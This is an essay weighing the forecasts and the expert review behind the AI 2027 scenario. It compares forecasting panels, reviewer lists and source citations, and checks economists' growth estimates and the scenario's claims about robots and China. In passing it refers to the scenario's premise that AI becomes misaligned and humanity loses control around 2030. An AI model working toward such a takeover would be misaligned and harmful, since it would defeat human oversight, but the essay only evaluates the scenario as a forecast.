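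Answers to questions about votes are also easy to misreport. LEAP asked what share of the panel would describe progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the answers as the probability of each outcome. But a person who is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 25%, even if they see no chance of rapid progress themselves. The Institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

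*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the spread in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from individual experts' own uncertainty. It also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

### FutureSearch's second opinion

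*AI 2027* included some outside forecasts. The AI Futures Project credits four forecasters from FutureSearch with independent work on timelines, takeoff and revenue. *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) says FutureSearch helped forecast the superhuman coder and the two research milestones after it. FutureSearch also worked out how a leading AI company could reach $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027.

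FutureSearch's median for the superhuman coder was November 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Its forecasters used the same benchmarks-and-gaps method and accepted Lifland's dates for AI matching the best humans on RE-Bench. Schwarz explains in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast* that they disagreed mainly about what would come next. The table shows the four largest differences, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

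| Gap after RE-Bench | FutureSearch | Lifland and Jurkovic, average | FutureSearch's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling large codebases | 11 | 3 | Very large changes may need new kinds of training data |
| Working without tests and detailed instructions | 18.3 | 4.5 | Creating or checking examples of six-month tasks could itself take months |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 13.5 | 6.5 | Running costs will fall about tenfold a year, not fiftyfold |
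| Anything else | 14.7 | 4.3 | AI agents will have to divide up work and communicate |

These differences add up to a little over three years. FutureSearch also doubted that leading companies would put most of their resources into AI for their own use rather than into consumer products. If progress is slower, governments have more time to intervene.

The forecasters chose most of their own inputs but worked within the authors' model. If RE-Bench was a poor starting point, as Lifland and Kokotajlo later conceded it might have been, FutureSearch's dates have the same problem. The company's disagreement is better evidence that the gap estimates were uncertain than that 2033 is right. Six months later, FutureSearch (2025) said it had predicted a wait about three times as long as the other forecasters had. Its predicted wait was about three times as long as Jurkovic's, but less than twice as long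 as Lifland's.

### Comparing the dates

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median forecast date for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. The next table compares these dates with those from the other groups.

| Forecasters | Asked in | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
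| Metaculus | 2025 | AGI | 2031 |
| FutureSearch | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if the panel agrees before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if the panel agrees before 2100 | 2050 |

FutureSearch's date looks close to Metaculus's, but FutureSearch was forecasting a superhuman coder, which would probably come before AGI, so its forecast was more cautious. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to meet than AI Impacts' "every task". LEAP's experts still gave a later date, and they answered more than a year after the AI Impacts survey. The difference could come from the strict conditions, the vote or the choice of experts. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so people who already think AGI is close may be more likely to take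 part.

The *AI 2027* authors have since published new forecasts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites one of them, the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### How accurate the panels have been

Some shorter-range forecasts can already be scored, unlike those for 2047. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Both groups in the 2022 tournament had thought this very unlikely, though domain experts came closer, giving it an 8.6% chance compared with the superforecasters' 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

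LEAP's forecasts for METR's time horizons also look too slow. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If the horizon doubled every 207 days, METR's older and slower rate, starting from 8 May, it would pass eight hours in February 2027. One strong model could be ahead of the trend, but growth would have to slow sharply for the date to be 2030.

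Another group did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. This gives some support to people with short timelines, but predicting next year's test scores is much easier than predicting when machines will do every job.

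There is little evidence that knowing more about AI makes someone better at predicting its future. The experts were closer on the Olympiad, while the superforecasters look closer on time horizons. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that specialists have often forecast poorly, and that when answers differ this widely, most of them must be wrong. Averaging the answers can still give a fairly accurate forecast if individual errors cancel out, but it can't correct an error that most respondents share, such as underestimating progress.

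Panels are also poorly suited to long chains of events. Suppose a scenario contains ten events in order, and the probability of each may depend on which of the earlier ones happened. A complete forecast would need 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 probabilities, and no panel will answer that many questions about one scenario. Organisers mostly ask about each event on its own, which doesn't show how the events affect each other.

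Conditional forecasts can still test a few of the most important links. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, so they thought automated research would make a rapid acceleration much more likely but still improbable. That threefold speed-up is larger than the doubling that METR has since estimated at Anthropic.

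## Who was consulted and who reviewed the drafts

Most of the outside experts who contributed to *AI 2027* commented on drafts rather than giving probabilities. On the scenario's front page, Kokotajlo and colleagues report feedback from over 100 people, but on its About page the AI Futures Project says that hundreds of people reviewed the text. Kokotajlo later said that about a hundred people from companies, nonprofits, universities and government had commented. These figures are compatible if the team sent drafts to hundreds of people and about a hundred replied, though the authors don't explain the difference.

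In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says he wrote the first version in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Oliver Habryka recalls dozens of revisions, with comments from many dozens of people, perhaps hundreds. He considers it the most intense review he has seen for any big writing project, but he helped build the website, so he isn't neutral.

Reviewers could change the scenario's computing figures more easily than its timing or pace. Lifland told AXRP that the team could adjust those figures without disturbing the story. Moving the takeoff to 2028, or making it half as fast, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes of that kind.

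### The names on the list

The AI Futures Project thanks 79 reviewers by name, all of whom agreed to be acknowledged. They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI scientists, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry's claims. The Project doesn't give the reviewers' professions, so the table is a rough, independent count based on their public careers. It covers only people whose main field is easy to establish, and several would fit in more than one row.

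| Main field | At least | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance and policy | 13 | Helen Toner, Miles Brundage, Samuel Hammond |
| Technical AI research, including safety | 11 | Yoshua Bengio, Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris |
| Philosophy | 2 | Joe Carlsmith, William MacAskill |
| Forecasting | 2 | Tolga Bilge, Nuño Sempere |
| Economics | 1 | Anton Korinek |
| Cognitive science | 1 | Gary Marcus |
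| Not sorted | 49 | |

This neither confirms nor contradicts the claim of dozens of experts in each of the two main fields, because many reviewers are unnamed or not sorted by field. But other kinds of expertise look scarce. Korinek is the only well-known academic economist. Nobody on the list is widely known as a virologist or a scholar of Chinese politics, although the story depends on decisions by China's leaders and one of its endings depends on a biological weapon. Toner did study China's AI industry in Beijing before moving to Georgetown University.

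Specialists in these fields may still have seen a draft. If 200 people reviewed the text, the list covers fewer than 40% of them. Serving officials, AI company employees and people who disliked the draft have obvious reasons to stay anonymous.

Being on the list doesn't imply agreement either. The list includes Steve Newman, who later argued that the takeoff forecast ignored bottlenecks, and Ryan Greenblatt, who defended part of that forecast but expected a slower takeoff. It also includes Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the timelines supplement and so wasn't an outsider.

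### Comments, estimates, reviews and endorsements

An outside expert can comment on a draft, supply an estimate for a model, publish a signed review or endorse the finished work. These roles give readers very different amounts of assurance.

Commenting on a draft is the weakest form of expert input, because authors can ignore comments and readers usually can't see them. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus says he read "a little piece of it in draft". According to a comment on titotal's critique, the AI 2027 team had sent him the full draft and the supplements. Kokotajlo has cited Marcus as a sceptic who read a draft and liked it. Marcus says in his article that he did like the project at first, for drawing attention to a real problem, but he also calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". These accounts can all be true, but a reader who saw only Marcus's name among the reviewers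 wouldn't know about any of them.

The comments also missed much of the timelines supplement, the part that most needed checking. The team shared it with everyone who received the later drafts, but Lifland thinks almost none of them looked at it. No reviewer raised the problems that Peter Johnson and titotal found within about two months of publication. The large number of reviewers is therefore some evidence that people scrutinised the story, but very little that they scrutinised the model behind its date.

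An estimate, such as FutureSearch's later date for the superhuman coder, is more useful to readers because they can compare it with the authors' own. Lifland says the team mainly wanted FutureSearch's forecasters to estimate the inputs and didn't specifically ask what they thought of the model's structure. The forecasters still formed some opinions, and much preferred benchmarks-and-gaps to time-horizon extension.

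Bengio's endorsement is on the front page of *AI 2027*. He highly recommends reading the scenario and says that this type of content can illustrate emerging risks and help people notice important questions. He also says that "nobody has a crystal ball", and he doesn't endorse the year 2027 or any other figure in the forecast.

*AI 2027* was published without a signed review, in which an expert explains publicly what they examined and where they disagree. A critique by the pseudonymous writer titotal has a similar level of detail, but it came out after *AI 2027* was published. titotal ran the code, focused on a single supplement, and asked Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, to check the critique for factual errors before posting it. Lifland did so, although he disagreed with much of it.

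### Calls for outside checking

A commenter who works in climate research argued that scenarios like this can harm readers' mental health, so authors who want a lot of publicity should first persuade a sample of relevant experts, including critics of short timelines, to vouch for the work's rigour. As an alternative, the commenter suggested publishing expert commentary alongside the scenario so that less informed readers could see the main disagreements. They said respectable climate groups had also published disaster scenarios, but generally after much more review.

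Kokotajlo replied that his first priority was to work out what the future might look like and explain it clearly. He didn't see how approval from sceptics would help distressed readers, since it would make the scenario harder to dismiss. He considered *AI 2027* far more rigorous than other AI scenarios, but didn't claim that it had received more review than any climate scenario. He liked the idea of publishing critiques alongside future work, and the team later paid a critic of *AI 2040*.

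He is probably right that favourable reviews wouldn't make frightening forecasts less frightening. But the commenter was also asking for help with judging the forecasts, which even an unfavourable review can provide. Readers would have learned more from a virologist who found the biological attack plausible, or an economist who found the robot factories much too fast, than from a list of names.

Other critics wanted the authors to submit their work to a peer-reviewed journal. A supportive reader, commenting on a post by the AI Futures Project, said the economist Tyler Cowen took this view, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the public debate was itself the peer review. The reader worried that lay people have no clear way to tell which institutions or critics to trust. The reader added that being right might not be enough, because some of the people who predicted the 2008 financial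 crisis lost their influence once others decided they were cranks.

Kokotajlo answered that many prestigious experts, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, already say the risks are real, and that maximising prestige didn't seem to be his comparative advantage. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks AI risk is a fringe concern, but it doesn't address specific figures that a referee could have questioned, such as the 10% by which each doubling time shortened in the timelines model.

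Journals are also slow. AI Impacts ran its third survey in 2023, and the refereed paper about it appeared in 2025. A similar delay would have held up *AI 2027* until late 2026 or 2027, long after the dates of its first predictions. This is a good reason not to wait for a journal, but a weaker reason to skip independent review, because authors can publish a draft while referees read it, and many journals publish the referees' reports with the final paper.

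AI specialists' forecasting record, including their wrong forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad, is another reason for caution about refereeing, and they shouldn't have a veto over a forecast's dates. But referees can do more than judge dates, and they needn't be AI specialists. For example, titotal claims no expertise in AI but found the faults in the timelines model.

*AI 2027*'s best defence is that its supplements and code are public, which lets others check the model but doesn't show that anyone has. Many refereed papers give readers less to work with, and titotal's critique would have been much harder to write without the code. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander credits the supplements with turning a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution", but he also noticed that many people didn't know they existed.

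### Reviewers who think alike

A hundred reviewers are much less useful if they share the same assumptions. Statisticians have a formula for this when people's estimates are averaged. If there are n estimates with equally variable errors, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the average is as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The following figures show the effect for 100 reviewers.

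| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent estimates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 3 |

Nobody has measured the correlation among the reviewers of *AI 2027*. The formula also applies only loosely to comments, since a single reviewer can find a mistake that everyone else missed, but only by checking something the others didn't. Apparently nobody who saw the timelines supplement before publication thought to test an absurd starting point, as Johnson did.

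Many of the named reviewers work in the small field of AI safety and governance. At least three of them, Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Aryan Bhatt, work at Redwood Research. One critic argues that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety but probably kept most of its assumptions, including a heavy emphasis on computing power. It's hard to infer someone's beliefs from their former employer, but the critic is right that a person can disagree with a company about safety and still share its view of how AI will develop.

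The team consulted some people with different views. Besides Marcus, Kokotajlo mentions Dean W. Ball, who is more favourable to accelerating AI and had longer timelines, at least until shortly before publication. Kokotajlo says Ball also liked the draft. Two sceptics out of about a hundred people would barely change an average, but they could still have found important mistakes.

Outsiders can also have trouble being heard after publication. In *The AI 2027 report is not backed up by evidence*, Davies accused *AI 2027* of misrepresenting its sources. One commenter compared the forum where he had posted to a professional community, such as physics, and told him that he lacked many of the prerequisites its members take for granted. Physicists do expect shared knowledge of each other, which saves them from repeating basic arguments, but *AI 2027* was written for the general public. Its claims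 about published papers should make sense to a reader who hasn't learned a forum's background assumptions.

### The charge of misusing sources

Davies's main example is a passage about iterated distillation and amplification, the training method that produces Agent-3. Amplification means using more computing power to get a better answer, for example by letting a model think for longer or running many copies. Distillation means training a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly and with less computing power. Developers can then repeat the process with the new model.

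Kokotajlo and colleagues write that "self-improvement for general intelligence had seen minor successes" before 2027, and link to *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, a 2018 paper by Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei. They add that early versions of the method had worked for years on problems with clear answers, such as mathematics and coding. In their scenario, by 2027 AI can judge more subjective work well enough for the method to improve AI at many tasks. Davies objects that the 2018 paper contains no evidence for such a leap.

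He is right about the paper, which does not show even a minor success in self-improvement for general intelligence. Christiano and his co-authors tested the method on five toy algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. They used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human who would normally break a problem into smaller ones, and they explicitly left a convincing demonstration on complex real-world tasks to future work.

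A defender replied that the link supports only the sentence about minor successes, and that the authors don't offer it as evidence for the later leap. This answers the more serious accusation, because the leap is part of the story, set in early 2027, and a reader can see that it's a forecast. But as Davies pointed out, the link doesn't support the sentence about minor successes either.

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), also linked from the same passage, is more relevant. Google researchers had a model answer each question many times, kept the reasoning that led to its most common answer, and trained the model on it. Its score on a test of school mathematics rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Davies says this paper doesn't support the authors' claims, but it does show amplification and distillation working on problems with clear answers, though not on problems where good answers are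 hard to tell from bad ones.

In *Mistakes in AI 2027 part 2*, Davies continues his review and discusses a passage about training AI to reason carefully about its rules. He argues that an article cited there contains no evidence that AI can reason. In *AI 2027 Misrepresents Scientific Reports, Part 3*, he examines the references for Agent-2's research skills. Because Agent-2 is fictional, existing papers can't show what it can do, but they can make such a system seem more plausible.

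The passage on distillation has one poorly chosen citation and a forecast without enough support. These flaws are far from enough to show repeated misrepresentation throughout *AI 2027*. A careful referee would probably have asked for a different citation and an explanation of how AI would learn to judge subjective work. The explanation matters more, because much of the later story depends on AI improving beyond tasks that are easy to check. Shlegeris, who co-wrote the first paper, is among the named reviewers, so the team had access to someone who knew what it showed, but it isn't public whether he read that passage.

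### Bounties and bets

The AI Futures Project also pays people to find mistakes, which few journals do. Its bounties are open to anyone, regardless of credentials, and give the authors a reason to take corrections seriously.

But the bounties are too small to pay for a full review. At $100 an hour, the $500 that titotal received would cover five hours of a specialist's time, and the critique was almost as long as the supplement it examined. The programme therefore relies on people who already want to check the work. The corrections it pays for may also arrive after most readers have seen the original. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, well before titotal's critique appeared.

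Diego Basch bet the team $100 at even odds that AI wouldn't reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. To expect a profit, the team has to put the chance of reaching it above 50%, which fits Jurkovic's median of 2028 better than Lifland's of 2030. The team's bet with Jan Kulveit on the scenario's overall accuracy is a much weaker sign of confidence in the scenario, because at those odds they need only an 11% chance of winning to break even.

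The judge also matters when a bet is about how accurate a whole story was. Kulveit's possible judges include Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who is on the list of reviewers. The three leading AI systems at the time may also take part. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that most of the bets people offered them were effectively about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. They asked for bets on what would happen if one did, which would test more of the forecast.

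Even a well-designed bet can't replace a review, because it may take years to settle and a forecaster can win for the wrong reasons. Basch could be right about 2028 even if the timelines model were sound, since under the model, later dates have a substantial chance.

### What formal assessments do differently

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports are the standard reference on climate science, has a much more formal process. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected scientific leadership selects them. Outside experts comment on a first draft, then experts and governments comment on a second. Review editors check that the authors have considered every substantive comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and responses. The authors addressed more than 78,000 comments on the 2021 report on the physical science of climate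 change. Governments then approved its summary line by line.

The *International AI Safety Report* has a faster and lighter process. About 100 experts contribute, and an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international bodies comments on drafts. The independent experts who write the report have the final say on its content. Bengio chairs the project, and Sören Mindermann was the scientific lead of its first edition. Both are also named reviewers of the *AI 2027* scenario, but their level of responsibility was different there. Bengio oversees the report's conclusions, whereas he reviewed the scenario and recommended reading it.

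Neither process would suit a scenario forecast without changes. Both assessments mainly summarise existing research, whereas *AI 2027* makes guesses about events that nobody has studied because they haven't happened. An IPCC report takes years and needs the approval of governments, which would not approve a story in which China steals an American company's AI. Expert panels can also push authors towards claims that nobody strongly objects to, and *AI 2027* was meant to make specific ones.

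The most useful practice to borrow would be publishing the comments and responses. If *AI 2027* had included them, readers could have seen which objections the team accepted, which it rejected, and why. They might also have noticed that almost nobody had commented on the timelines model.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, convened an independent group of experts for structured feedback sessions on its AI scenarios. It also sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, and joined a study group where scenario writers criticise each other's work. Using an independent group is an improvement on circulating drafts among friends and colleagues. The informal exchanges probably catch mistakes too, but if every project consults the others, their agreement is weaker evidence that any of them is right.

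## What economists and other specialists say about specific claims

Few of the named reviewers of *AI 2027* are economists, virologists or scholars of Chinese politics. Specialists have since published work relevant to several of the scenarios' claims, although most weren't trying to review a scenario. The gap between the forecasts and specialist opinion is easiest to measure in economics.

### Growth of 4% or 85%

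Kokotajlo and colleagues write in an appendix that economic growth in *AI 2027* accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. An economy that now doubles every 20 years would then double about every eight months. The group's 2026 proposal, *AI 2040*, depicts growth of roughly 85% a year by 2032–33, according to Rodriguez and Cox. This growth occurs during a slowdown in which countries have agreed to stop at AI that outperforms top human experts and to limit economic growth to 100% a year. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* quotes a footnote in which world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70% a year on average. Romeo Dean, a computer scientist by training, led the economic modelling, according to a column by the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026).

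Published forecasts of the extra growth from AI over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30% a year, according to Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Anton Korinek, the economist among the *AI 2027* reviewers, co-wrote a 2023 estimate that adds 2.8 percentage points a year, according to Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. But he has also modelled an economy with human-level AI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year. Forecasts depend heavily on what they assume AI can do, so a fair comparison has to hold that assumption fixed.

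Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to do this by surveying five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample contained 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour. Even so, only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted (3%) finished it. Just two of the 69 economists came from the list of Nobel laureates and other prominent names. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers to correct for this, which had a small to moderate effect on the growth forecasts.

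Participants forecast GDP growth overall, and then under each of three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days and outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent. Robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI offers it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but businesses need not have adopted it yet. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

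The table shows each group's median forecast for annual growth, with 80% ranges in brackets. The "AI experts" group combines AI company staff and policy researchers.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
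| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

The typical forecast is for annual economic growth of about 2.5%, or around 4% if AI progress is rapid. An economy doubles in about 18 years at 4% growth and in less than 14 months at 85%.

Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about AI. The superintelligence in *AI 2027* is far more capable than the AI in the rapid scenario, but the AI in *AI 2040* is much closer to the rapid scenario's. The Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study describes robots that can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than humans. The survey didn't specify how many such robots there would be, whereas *AI 2040* has an AI population that doubles once or twice a year. An economist could accept all the abilities in the rapid scenario and still expect businesses to take decades to use them.

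Karger and colleagues found that this kind of judgement explains most of the disagreement about the long run. Their respondents differed more over what highly capable AI would do to the economy than over how soon it would arrive. Cunningham had argued the opposite. The economists mentioned slow adoption, ageing populations, policy responses, infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies. They expected that if AI progressed rapidly, 55% of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now. In *AI 2040*, 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

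The survey is less informative about extreme outcomes. Its median doesn't show the minority who expect explosive growth, and the researchers capped growth at 10% when they pooled the individual forecasts, although some AI experts had forecast much more. The figures for 2025–29 are also a poor test, because AI might not reach the rapid scenario's abilities until the very end of the period. Still, if the economists' 80% range for the 2040s is even roughly right, a forecast of 85% growth is far more than slightly optimistic.

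In Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, one speaker expects economists to call them insane for saying growth could reach 10% a year by 2035, and AI people to do the same because the figure is only 10%.

### Weak links

Growth economists have a more specific reason to expect modest effects from very capable AI. They describe production as a set of tasks that depend on each other, so the tasks that improve least limit total output. Michael Kremer made a version of this argument in 1993, citing the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later applied similar reasoning to AI and concluded that whatever is essential but hard to improve may limit growth, however good the economy becomes at everything else.

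Suppose tasks that AI can do account for a share s of spending, and AI greatly increases their output while everything else stays the same. If these tasks are poor substitutes for the others (with an elasticity of substitution of one half), Amdahl's law applies to the whole economy, and total output can rise by at most a factor of 1/(1 − s). The next table shows that limit and the annual growth it would add if the economy took 20 years or five years to reach it.

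| Share of spending automated | Largest rise in output | Growth a year over 20 years | Growth a year over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4% | 15% |
| 80% | 5 times | 8% | 38% |
| 95% | 20 times | 16% | 82% |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% | 151% |

If AI takes over half of the economy gradually, growth is close to what the survey's respondents expect. Growth like that in *AI 2040* requires AI to take over nearly everything within a few years. The argument shows how much the forecast depends on the last few tasks, but it doesn't rule the forecast out.

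Binder's (2026) good reply, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, is that if people still have to do one task in 20, workers who lose other jobs can move into it, so production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. His arithmetic is much like the economists'. An economy that reached 20 times today's output within a decade would have grown faster than any in history, though that limit is low for a superintelligence.

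He also objects to measuring growth by GDP. When machines make more machines, manufactured goods become very cheap and their share of spending falls. If they make up a fifth of spending today, doubling their output adds about 20% to GDP at today's prices, and the next doubling adds less at the new, lower prices. An economist's forecast of moderate GDP growth could therefore be compatible with a huge increase in the number of robots, drones and factories, which matters more than GDP for the military parts of *AI 2027*. This argument doesn't support the 85% figure in *AI 2040*, because that figure is for GDP.

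Researchers can also add weak links to a model to get the answer they expected. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* raises this worry about the institute's own growth model, and reports that its researchers now think explosive growth could happen in a wider range of cases than they had thought. An earlier review, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), weighed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%, assuming someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

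### Robots, factories and power

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, so this would be about 22 times the 2024 rate. The raw materials needed would be modest, since twelve million robots at 70 kilograms each would weigh about as much as half a million cars, and the world makes more than 90 million vehicles a year. The difficulty is more likely to be in precision parts and the machines that make them.

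Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligence converts factories about five times faster than the United States did in the Second World War, and call this a reasonable but very uncertain guess. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and reached a rate of one aircraft an hour in 1944. At five times that speed, the same work would have taken about seven months. Willow Run was built new rather than converted, but it shows that the wartime pace was already fast and had the government's full support.

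They estimate growth after the conversion from how long a factory takes to produce its own weight. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, and the building probably weighs well under a million tons, so a robot economy might copy itself in under a year. The obvious weakness is that a car factory doesn't make its own steel, batteries, chips or electricity, so the economy would have to copy the suppliers too.

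Binder's calculation includes them. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government sets out what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with figures for the equipment and buildings each one needs. In a simplified economy with one kind of machine, the formula would be

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output / capital needed to produce it

If $100 of machinery produced $70 of new machinery each year, after costs, an economy that reinvested everything would double in about a year. Today's economy can't do this because extra factories would have no workers. Binder assumes that robots remove that limit and finds that physical output could double roughly every year. With construction delays, doubling would still take well under two years. Without fossil fuels, it would take closer to two years at today's costs.

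This supports the estimate in *AI 2027* for an economy that is already full of robots, but Binder expects getting there to take longer. After human-level AI arrives, total output would need several years to double, because investors would all be bidding for the scarce machine tools needed to build robots. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is not far from the scenario's million a month. But in *AI 2027* the robot economy has filled its special zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, about two years after superintelligence. Binder assumes existing technology and no superintelligence. Superintelligence could justify the faster growth in *AI 2027*, but only through technology that nobody can examine yet.

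Binder has a doctorate in physics and works at the foundation that funded the economists' survey. His tables describe American production in 2017, when people did most of the work. He thinks that modern methods designed for robots would be faster, and he treats a few years of slow adoption as negligible, given that human-level AI might arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a delay of a few years would greatly change a scenario in which humanity loses control in 2030.

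The Algorithmic Bridge (2025), a newsletter whose author disclaims forecasting expertise, lists other sources of delay, including paperwork, public protest and governments shutting projects down. In *AI 2027*, governments waive most of the red tape in special economic zones. Binder thinks some country would always allow the robots because the profits would be so large. Both could be right, since one permissive country is enough to start a robot economy, even if many reluctant ones could keep it from spreading.

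### China

In *AI 2027*, the group that forms around DeepCent in mid-2026 has nearly half of China's AI computing power, and its central site receives more than 80% of new chips. This is a claim about the Chinese government, and the evidence so far points towards a more scattered industry. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable AI systems. These developers release their systems with open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

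Chinese policy has also had priorities other than concentrating chips in one place. In 2022 the government approved eight regional computing hubs, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy, including 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies China's AI industry, argues that countries have historically gained power from major technologies more by using them widely than by inventing them first. If Chinese leaders agree, they have less reason to take chips from ordinary companies and centralize them.

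None of this rules out a merger. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary is at first suspicious of software companies but changes his mind, and the companies take about a year to combine. A secret project could also exist alongside public competition. But the scenario departs sharply from existing policy, and a scholar of Chinese politics would have been well placed to judge what could cause such a change.

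Open releases also affect the story's most dramatic espionage, because stealing a model is worth more when the thief is far behind and can't get anything similar legally. *China's Mythos Moment*, from the Chinese technology and politics newsletter ChinaTalk, imagines several ways a Chinese company might match Claude Mythos. In one of them, the company puts the model online for free. The Algorithmic Bridge admits it could be wrong about China, but argues that *AI 2027* underrates Chinese researchers, who had probably already caught up with Americans on algorithms.

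The theft itself is plausible. Kokotajlo and colleagues borrow a five-level security scale from researchers at the RAND Corporation, who identified 38 ways to steal model weights. OpenBrain reaches the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not a determined state. Real spies have also used insiders. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. He had taken files about chips and data-centre software, so the case is stronger evidence that insiders can steal AI secrets than that they can steal model weights.

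It is harder to judge whether the two countries would race. According to Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027*, the scenario's leaders are far too reckless. The review argues that great powers fear anything that could undermine nuclear deterrence, so nobody would be "jubilant" at the prospect of a decisive advantage, and both sides would want to verify each other's abilities. This criticism applies mainly to the Americans in the story. By November 2027, the Chinese leader is frightened of misaligned AI and offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty, but the US president rejects the offer because he thinks he is winning.

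*AI 2027* may also underestimate China's manufacturing strength. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. In one branch of another scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China takes a narrow lead by producing more robots and, largely as a result, more computing power. These advantages should matter more the slower the takeoff is, whereas the American lead in chips matters most if the outcome is decided within a year.

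### Cyber security

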